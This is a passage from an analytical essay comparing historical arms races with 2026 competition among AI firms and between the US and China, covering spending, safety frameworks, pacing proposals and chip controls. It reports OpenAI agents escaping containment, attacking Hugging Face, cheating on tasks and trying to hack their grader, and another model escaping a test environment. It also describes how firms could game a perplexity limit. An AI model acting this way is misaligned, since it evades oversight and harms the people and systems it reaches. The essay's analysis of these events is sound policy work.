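These figures understate the error for missiles, because the Soviet Union had already built or started many of them when the secretaries made their forecasts. For missiles not yet started, the midpoints of their forecasts were only 33 percent of the actual increase in ICBMs and 47 percent of the increase in submarine missiles. Even in the missile-gap years, American analysts underestimated Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe, by about as much as they overestimated ICBMs.

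Wohlstetter thought that forecasters, embarrassed at having overestimated Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap, went on to underestimate them. Many also assumed that Soviet leaders shared a common American view that a force able to destroy a few cities was enough. In the terms of Novikov and colleagues, the forecasters were playing against a phantom Soviet Union that reasoned like an American strategist.

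The 51 forecasts are strong evidence that overestimation was not universal, but they are not independent of one another. They come from only ten years, and the same Soviet build-up made many of them wrong. The series also begins in 1962, just after the missile gap.

Halperin and Stone objected that Wohlstetter had counted missiles and bombers but ignored their quality. The United States had expected Soviet MIRVs and accurate missiles sooner than they arrived, and it had used those forecasts, and others about Soviet and Chinese deployments, to justify its own MIRVs and ABM systems. Halperin and Stone also denied that serious analysts believed the United States always overestimated the threat. They argued that officials could make a small threat look large by disclosing secret estimates selectively, whatever the full estimates showed.

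McNamara's 1966 memorandum on missile defense shows that a government can underestimate a rival's buildup and still plan for the worst case. The Soviet Union was deploying ICBMs faster than the previous year's intelligence estimate had predicted, but no faster than the "higher than expected" case on which the United States had based its program. To judge whether a government overreacted, a historian therefore needs to know both the forecast it considered most likely and the one it used to choose its forces.

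Wohlstetter also argued that a high forecast need not raise spending. McNamara had rejected a heavy ABM system partly because he expected that the Soviet Union could overwhelm it. In the early 1950s, by contrast, American planners had underestimated future Soviet missiles and hydrogen bombs, which made a large air-defense program look more worthwhile than it was.

Adjusted for inflation, American strategic spending fell from more than $19 billion in its peak years, between 1956 and 1961, to $6.77 billion in 1974. Soviet strategic spending rose over the same period, and Wohlstetter concluded that two countries moving in opposite directions were not racing. But between about 1960 and 1972, the number of American offensive warheads rose by roughly half while their average yield fell by more than three-quarters. A rival worried about stopping those warheads might not have been reassured by the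 lower budget.

Paul C. Warnke, another former defense official, replied that the superpowers resembled "apes on a treadmill", copying each other without getting anywhere. He proposed that the United States suspend many of its new programs and continue the suspension only if the Soviet Union showed similar restraint, as his grandson recounts in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019). This would have directly tested how the Soviet Union responded to American restraint, which neither Wohlstetter's counts nor Warnke's metaphor could do.

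### Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–92

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers for artificial intelligence. These computers would run many processors at once and use logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from facts and rules. The ministry had presented the plan to foreign as well as Japanese experts at a conference in 1981.

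Many of the foreign visitors feared that Japan would take the lead in computing. Treleaven recalls in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that European delegations left believing Japan had a better way of organizing industrial research and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. In the United States, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in a popular 1983 book that Americans were losing a new industrial war.

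Several large programs soon followed. The Japanese figure comes from *Fifth Generation Computer*, an encyclopedia article.

| Program | Began | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982 | Just under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million, in total |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, US Defense Department | 1983 | $1 billion planned over ten years |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), United States | 1983 | Pooled funds from about two dozen companies |
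| Alvey Programme, Britain | 1983 | £350 million over five years |
| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984 | 1.5 billion European currency units for the first phase, half of it from the Community |

The Strategic Computing Initiative alone planned to spend about three times what Japan eventually spent. The American program had aims of its own, including self-driving vehicles and other military uses of AI, so this ratio does not measure how strongly the United States reacted to Japan.

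Treleaven writes that Europe established ESPRIT, and Britain Alvey, in response to the Japanese project. *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過* (Hwang, 1992), a Korean assessment, similarly calls the project an important prompt for Alvey and MCC. But Treleaven also describes problems that Europe had reason to fix anyway. Companies and universities in different countries had almost no contact with each other, and most researchers looked to the United States for technical leadership. In Britain, supporters of AI also wanted to reverse the damage from a pessimistic government-commissioned report of 1973. The Japanese plan probably affected the timing and scale of these programs more than the basic case for them. To measure its effect, a historian would need the budgets officials were considering before the 1981 conference.

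Japan did not gain the lead that its rivals had feared. The Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025) calls the project a commercial failure but credits it with significant advances in the theory of concurrent logic programming, in which parts of a program run at the same time. A common explanation is that ordinary computers improved so quickly that specialized machines lost their advantage.

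Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the project should not be judged by its commercial results, because it was meant to do basic research for the benefit of the international community and never to make Japanese industry more competitive. Even if this was the intention from the start, foreign governments were responding to what they thought the research would make possible. In 1992 Japan announced that it would publish all the results, which would have made any lead harder to exploit.

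The responses also produced useful work. American funding supported research on parallel computing, speech recognition and self-driving vehicles. Treleaven found that early joint research by companies and universities, before they competed over products, became the standard form of government support in Europe. Treleaven considered the plan the most valuable part of the Japanese project, because experts had gathered knowledge from around the world, agreed on a direction and shared the result with industry. A mistaken fear of Japan may therefore have helped secure funding for research that was worth doing anyway, but that doesn't show that these programs were the best use of the money.

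### What outsiders could check

Rivals in the three races needed different kinds of information about each other. Satellites could count Soviet missile silos, but a photograph of a Tallinn site could not show what its missile could hit. A rival can also be open about its plans and still cause alarm if nobody can tell whether they will work. The Japanese plan was public from the beginning, but inspection could not have revealed whether logic programming would lead to better computers, because the researchers themselves did not know.

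Correcting a mistaken estimate also had less effect once money was committed. Better intelligence ended the belief in a missile gap within months, but the United States kept adding missiles for years. The American MIRV program also continued after the reassessment of Tallinn and the ABM Treaty. A correction can prevent a purchase more easily before military services, companies and researchers come to depend on it.

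Such groups often promote alarming forecasts, but a forecast isn't wrong just because they benefit from it. In the late 1960s, many commentators dismissed Pentagon warnings about Soviet missiles as an annual bid for money, while the Soviet Union was building more missiles than the Pentagon had predicted. A forecaster's record is a better guide to whether a forecast is right than the forecaster's motive, provided the record includes the forecasts that turned out too low.

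Famous races are a poor sample for judging how often forecasts about rivals come true or lead to escalation. The missile gap has a memorable name and helped decide an election, so it has attracted many historians. The longer period of underestimation that followed has no such name, and Wohlstetter had to reconstruct it from newly declassified statements. Few people have written about forecasts that were roughly right or prompted no response. A fairer test would start with every forecast a government made about a rival over a fixed period and record which led to new spending and which came true.

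## How AI firms respond to each other

AI firms publish very few of their forecasts, whereas governments eventually declassify some of the forecasts behind old arms races. Outsiders therefore have to infer what AI firms expect of each other from budgets, release dates, safety rules and public statements, all of which customers and investors also influence.

### Spending on data centers

In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that underinvesting in AI was a much greater risk for the company than overinvesting, because spare data centers would still be useful. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late was the bigger risk.

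Both men were saying that a firm would lose more by building too little than by building too much. If a firm would lose four times as much by lacking a data center it needs as by owning one it doesn't, it should build whenever it sees more than a 20 percent chance of needing one. A firm could reason this way about customer demand alone, without considering rivals. Zuckerberg's worry had more to do with a race, because he feared being out of position when superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrived.

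*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how much the largest spenders plan to invest each year. The shares in the table are calculated from the midpoint of each range.

| | 2026 plan in January ($ billion) | 2026 plan in October ($ billion) | Share in January | Share in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 31% | 30% |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 28% | 27% |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 19% | 19% |
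| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | 22% | 23% |

The total rose by about 13 percent in nine months, and no firm's share moved by more than two percentage points. In the third quarter, the four firms spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. This pattern is consistent with an inflationary dynamic, but also with a boom in which every firm's customers wanted more.

AI firms have real customers for their computing power. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reported strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses, which rent out computing power. 财闻's *微软Azure首秀超预期，谷歌营收利润遭双杀* (2026), a Chinese report on the same results, said Microsoft's cloud business grew 48 percent, more than expected. It also described disappointing revenue and profit at Google's parent, Alphabet, yet Google left its spending plan unchanged.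 Rivalry may explain that decision, or Google may just have ordered the equipment long before.

Demand from cloud customers is a weaker explanation for Meta's spending, because Meta built its business on advertising. Meta raised the bottom of its planned spending range by $5 billion in October. Microsoft cut its planned spending by the same amount, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, so a lower budget doesn't always mean a firm has decided to slow down.

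A better test would be whether firms raise their spending plans after a rival makes an announcement that contains no information about their own customers. If they did, rivalry would be the likely reason. Quarterly plans can't be used for this test, because the firms report within days of each other and respond to much of the same news. Yearly military budgets have the same problem.

Investors have pushed in both directions. AI shares fell in mid-September, after the heads of the leading firms called for slower development. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, argues that such reactions give firms a strong reason not to slow down, especially as Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars. (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety concerns would delay its sale.)

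By November, investors were worried about the spending. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported concerns about financing, returns on AI spending and possible political limits on data centers. The four firms had announced their plans in October, before the drop. If they keep spending while their shareholders object, rivalry or demand will explain the build-up better than investor pressure does.

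### Memory chips and researchers

Firms also bid against each other for inputs whose supply can't grow quickly. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest makers of memory chips, for up to 900,000 silicon wafers a month. A firm that expects its rivals to sign such agreements has a reason to order early, before it knows how much it will need.

Supply agreements and other committed AI orders took up about half of the world's available memory capacity by December 2026, according to IDC estimates reported by Android Authority. IDC, a market research firm, expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 percent in 2026 and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14 percent. People outside the race are therefore paying some of its costs. High prices alone don't show that AI firms are ordering out of fear of each other, since ordinary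 demand also raises prices. It would be better evidence if firms canceled many orders once supply improved.

The market for researchers offers a clearer case of one firm responding to another, because the rival is named and there is a record of what changed. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. After several researchers left for Meta, Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, wrote to staff that the company was reviewing its pay. When a firm gives raises to its existing researchers, its costs go up but the field gains no new researchers.

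### Release dates

Managers at Google declared a "code red" in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the same phrase in a December 2025 memo, after Google's Gemini 3 had impressed reviewers. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed other work, including advertising. Both firms were reacting to products their rival had already released, which doesn't require a forecast.

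In autumn 2026 Google released four models in seven weeks. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, on November 18, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. OpenAI and Anthropic released models in the same period, but the timing alone does not show that each launch was a response to the one before.

Chance alone would produce many such pairs. If Google's four releases fell on random days within the seven weeks, there would be a 46 percent chance that at least one came in the week after a given rival launch. With two rival launches in separate weeks, there would be a 74 percent chance that Google appeared to respond to at least one of them.

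Firms may also speed up at the same time because of a shared cause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If every firm benefits from this, their launches will come closer together even if none is watching the others.

An analyst would need more than a list of release dates to show that one AI firm responded to another. They would need the launch date the firm had planned before its rival's news, and the actual date would have to differ from it. An internal message giving the reason for the change would help, as would evidence that the firm dropped features or shortened its safety tests to meet the new date. A firm that moved its launch ahead of a rival's expected one would be anticipating the rival rather than reacting to it.

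Firms can also delay releases. Anthropic recently pushed back the release schedule for its most advanced models, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). But a later release doesn't necessarily mean slower development, and a firm that keeps improving a model in private makes it harder for rivals to judge its progress.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

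Three leading firms have published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and all three have made part of their conduct depend on what other developers do.

| Document | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3, February 2026 | Anthropic aims to match or exceed rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
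| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 version | Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

OpenAI's clause sets the strictest conditions for weakening safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, so a mistaken forecast is not enough to trigger the clause. It must also announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stood at 8 on some scale and the rival's at 3, that last condition alone would still let OpenAI drop to just above 3, so the least careful developer could end up setting the standard for the others.

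Anthropic's clause depends on who is ahead. If two firms are close, each may honestly believe that the other leads, and then neither has to delay. This version also replaced an earlier promise to stop training if safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said at the time that it made little sense for one company to make such promises while its competitors went ahead. His statement is unusually direct evidence that a firm changed its rules because of what it expected its rivals to do.

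Firms can rewrite their safety frameworks whenever they like. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a new one covering a model's whole life cycle, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the firms' proposals to slow down.

### From Davos to the September essay

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favor a pause if everyone else paused. By late July, the leaders of the field disagreed openly about what to do. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Amodei called for mandatory safety testing on July 27. The next day, Zuckerberg argued for giving everyone access to powerful AI so that a few companies and governments would not control it.

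Also on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It now has 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted the tools to be ready in case a slowdown became necessary.

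According to the statement, each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes a similar argument. But if the firms meant what they said at Davos, their situation was closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma.

One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In a stag hunt, this can matter more than a private wish to slow down. A firm that sees a rival's chief scientist sign may become more confident that the rival would cooperate, and it knows that the rival can see which of the firm's own staff signed. However, signing required little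 sacrifice and committed no company to anything.

During the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a contained environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on their assigned tasks, and also tried to hack the system that graded them. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported OpenAI's call for a slower race on September 9.

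Amodei published his essay on September 12. He gave the accident as one reason to slow down and AI's growing role in building its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, as the other. In 2023, he wrote, extra time would have been of little use because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

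- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. He also argued that firms could coordinate their pace without losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. In effect, he proposed reversing the inflationary dynamic, so that everyone would slow down and relative positions would stay about the same.

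Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the general direction. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called such agreement rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. The endorsements reveal little about what each firm would do, because a firm that planned to race would also have endorsed the idea. Giving outside evaluators access is better evidence, because it makes later cheating harder to hide.

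### From the September pause to the November proposals

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after one of them escaped a test environment and gained limited internet access. The company said it did so "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The pause shows that a leading firm can stop for 11 days without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI was responding to its own accident, and it resumed before anyone could learn whether its rivals would follow.

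On September 29 the leading firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to police themselves. In early December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The accord extends part of Amodei's first step to rival firms, but it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

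By mid-November the word "pacing" was popular, but Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what it meant or how to put it into practice. Leicht argued that this let opponents attack things its supporters did not want, and let supporters promise benefits that would never arrive.

Two more detailed proposals followed on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Firms would also have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk.

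He also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic would also test a 14-day version of the waiting period on itself.

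A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out their own plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and a firm would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argued that without shared rules, cautious firms would fall behind. Hassabis, meanwhile, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

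InfoQ treated OpenAI's post as a response to Amodei's earlier arguments. But like close release dates, the gap of a few hours is poor evidence of a response, because both firms may have chosen the anniversary in advance. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed a way to measure the limits.

### How to measure a limit

Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A lower perplexity means better predictions. The model assigns a probability p to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), and its perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

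Pachocki published perplexity figures for OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onward, including one unreleased model. He accepted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). On December 4, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and wrote that he was "responding in kind".

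This is one of the clearest examples of AI firms responding to each other in 2026, and it led them to disclose more rather than move faster. But rivals that learn they are close may cut corners, a risk that Armstrong and colleagues identified. The curves show each firm's progress but cannot confirm that any firm is holding back.

Kaplan offered to work with others on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss alone because it leaves out reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model improves at tasks such as mathematics and programming by receiving rewards for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability, and o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have treated them the same. It would also encourage firms to get more out of reinforcement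 learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

Firms could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. A less obvious evasion would be to train the model with a perplexity of 4 to give one correct token in every hundred a probability of one in a million. Its perplexity would rise to about 4.5, so it would look less advanced while losing little of its ability. Larsen and colleagues think that competent auditors could probably catch flagrant cases, but that some changes in training methods would be hard to classify.

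Larsen and colleagues also worry that firms waiting at the limit would stockpile better training methods as researchers found them. A firm that then broke the agreement could use all of these methods at once and return to roughly where it would have been without the limit, so the temptation to cheat would grow the longer the limit lasted. Larsen and colleagues still favor adopting the limit, preferably with a restriction on the search for better methods.

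### Whether development slowed

Few of the steps taken in 2026 are binding. VandeHei and Allen observed that Amodei's September essay had led to no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks later. The table covers only steps that changed, or would change, what a firm does, so it leaves out endorsements.

| Step | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | No training or testing of its most capable models for 11 days | Nobody; it has ended |
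| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company, and have begun to do so | Anthropic, though evaluators could report a breach |
| White House accord | Safety teams and outside auditors by December 31 | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No pretraining of its next model until January | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's waiting period | No use of a new frontier model to improve later ones for 14 days | Anthropic |
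| Limits on perplexity | Nothing yet, because no firm has named a first limit | Nobody yet |

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate how long such steps would delay automation. If Anthropic's 14-day wait stayed in place while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, beginning in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

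Lifland expects the six-week pretraining delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but on these estimates a firm can announce a delay of weeks and lose only days. That makes the delay a weak signal of the kind Kydd described, because a firm determined to race could copy it without losing much time.

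By early December 2026, some releases and one pretraining run had slipped, but the firms' own figures showed no slowdown in development. Larsen and colleagues see a remarkable acceleration in OpenAI's loss curve over the past year or so. Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures, describes the November model as a marked advance on Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Anthropic probably did much of the work on that model before it decided on the delay, so the delay's effect might not appear until 2027.

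### Self-interest and weak commitments

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", in which a large company shapes the rules to suit itself. Large firms can absorb the fixed cost of audits and evaluators, but a small firm selling many custom models cannot. Commenters quoted by InfoQ were harsher, with one suggesting that Anthropic wanted to write the rules for everyone, OpenAI wanted a freeze before it ran out of money, and neither wanted to compete with Google, open models or China.

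The firms would benefit from some of these rules, and a leader has the most to gain if every firm stops where it is. But parts of Amodei's plan would burden Anthropic. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he would leave AI companies liable for harm even if they followed the federal rules. A firm that wanted only protection would probably ask for the opposite. Supporters of regulation also reply that small models can be dangerous, especially if users can download them and remove the safeguards. How much the plan would burden small firms depends largely on how the law defines a frontier model.

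Other critics think the firms are offering too little. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's race toward superintelligence leads others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but says a leader can also pull its rivals toward better practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but suspects that some recruits may name a practice just to fit in, which would mislead the other companies about its importance.

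The two sides differ partly over how fast the rest of the field would move if Anthropic slowed down. If its rivals mostly follow their own plans, Anthropic would lose its influence and gain little safety. If they are racing mainly because Anthropic is, its restraint could slow them too. Anthropic could find out which is true by slowing down substantially for several months and watching how its rivals respond. A delay worth two or three days would be too small to show this. Warnke wanted the United States to test the Soviet Union in much the same way.

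Lifland's main objection is that the American firms cannot solve the problem alone. Amodei believes the right choices could make the risks very small. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. They believe making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If they are right, American firms could cooperate perfectly with each other and still use up that lead before finishing the safety work.

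## How the United States and China respond to each other over AI

The American firms' plans to slow down depend partly on what China would do while they did. The US and Chinese governments have to make similar guesses about each other, and since 2022 they have acted on those guesses with export controls, subsidies, military plans and, more recently, a few joint safety measures. They usually publish reasons for these moves. Those may not be the real reasons, but they show whether a government claimed to be responding to something its rival had done or something it expected its rival to do.

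### Chip controls and China's own chips

Developers train the largest AI models on specialized chips, and the best of these are American designs, mostly Nvidia's. For years the US government was content to stay a couple of chip generations ahead of China. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned this "sliding scale" in a speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the United States now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained* quotes the passage in full.

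Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted China's access to high-end chips and the equipment for making them. One of its reasons was that China was already "rapidly developing exascale supercomputing capabilities" with military uses, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). At a public briefing, officials also tied the rules to Sullivan's aim, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). That aim was based on a forecast that these chips would matter so much that a small lead would not be enough.

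The difference between a sliding scale and a fixed limit on the chips China can buy grows with time. Suppose chips advance by one generation every two years. On a sliding scale, China can always buy chips that are two generations old, so it stays four years behind. If the limit starts at the same point but stays fixed, the best chip China can buy after ten years is seven generations old. A fixed limit therefore gives China more reason each year to make its own chips.

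China was trying to build up its own chip industry well before the US export controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and added a third phase of 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) in May 2024, roughly as much as the first two phases combined. The controls may have enlarged this effort.

American policy has since changed direction several times. In October 2023 the United States tightened the limits after Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below them. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, one of Nvidia's weaker chips, but reversed that decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Within weeks, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. In December President Trump also allowed sales of the stronger H200. It was still the best chip China could buy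 in November 2026, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said this was because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was many years behind.

Turning down better chips can make sense for a country that expects to lose access to them. Suppose imported chips give it 10 units of computing power a year and its own chips give it 6, but it falls to 2 if it relies on imports and the exporter cuts them off. Its own chips are then the better choice if it thinks a cutoff is more than 50 percent likely. Each reversal of US policy, even one in China's favor, makes the supply look less reliable. An American official who expects China to become self-sufficient anyway has less reason to keep selling, so the two countries' forecasts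 reinforce each other. Orders for the H200 may also have been low because the chip was getting old.

### From DeepSeek to the Pentagon's strategy

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first such model, o1, four months earlier. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, point out that OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors could learn from the release alone that the approach worked. In that sense, R1 was a response to something OpenAI had already done.

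The American response was mostly alarm. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, and Trump called R1 a "wake-up call". But the $500 billion Stargate data center venture could not have been a response to R1, because its backers announced it only a day after the release.

R1 also supported opposite conclusions about the chip controls. It showed that a Chinese company could come close to the frontier despite them. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests that the controls were working.

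The American AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", relied on the forecast, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for putting AI into many military systems. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, expected military AI to be a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials rarely accept extra danger so openly because of what a rival might do. Hegseth's statement does not show how much testing, if any, the Pentagon has since cut.

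### Distillation and the autumn of 2026

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September security advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other companies of distilling American models through millions of requests, many of them disguised. The agencies considered distillation the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

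China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. The dispute is over its scale and the evasion of access rules.

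Days later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI development to slow down. In the same essay, he asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centers (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It also reports that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's computing power. On December 2, Gao Wen, a government adviser on AI, rejected a slowdown, saying "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject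 US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

In October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts apps, online access and technology that is already public, so Chinese firms could keep selling their services abroad (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). In November the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. The rule makes overseas data centers identify their end users when they serve companies in China and several other countries (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

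| Move | Stated reason | Answer to a deed or a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Chinese supercomputers; the need for the largest possible lead | Both |
| US tightening, October 2023 | Chips designed to fall just below the limits | Deed |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The largest ecosystem will set world standards | Forecast |
| Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | Speed will decide military AI | Forecast |
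| US distillation advisory, September 2026 | Copying of American models | Deed, though China disputes it |
| China's rejection of a slowdown, September to December 2026 | American containment; the need to develop | Both |
| Chinese draft export controls, October 2026 | Possible misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software | Mostly forecast |
| US rule on remote access, November 2026 | Use of foreign data centers to get around the controls | Deed |

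The broad American policies came from forecasts, while the later rules closed gaps that Chinese or American companies had found. Officials can check whether a gap has closed, but when they act on a forecast that the largest ecosystem will set the world's standards, there is no level of effort at which they can safely stop.

### What each side believes about the other

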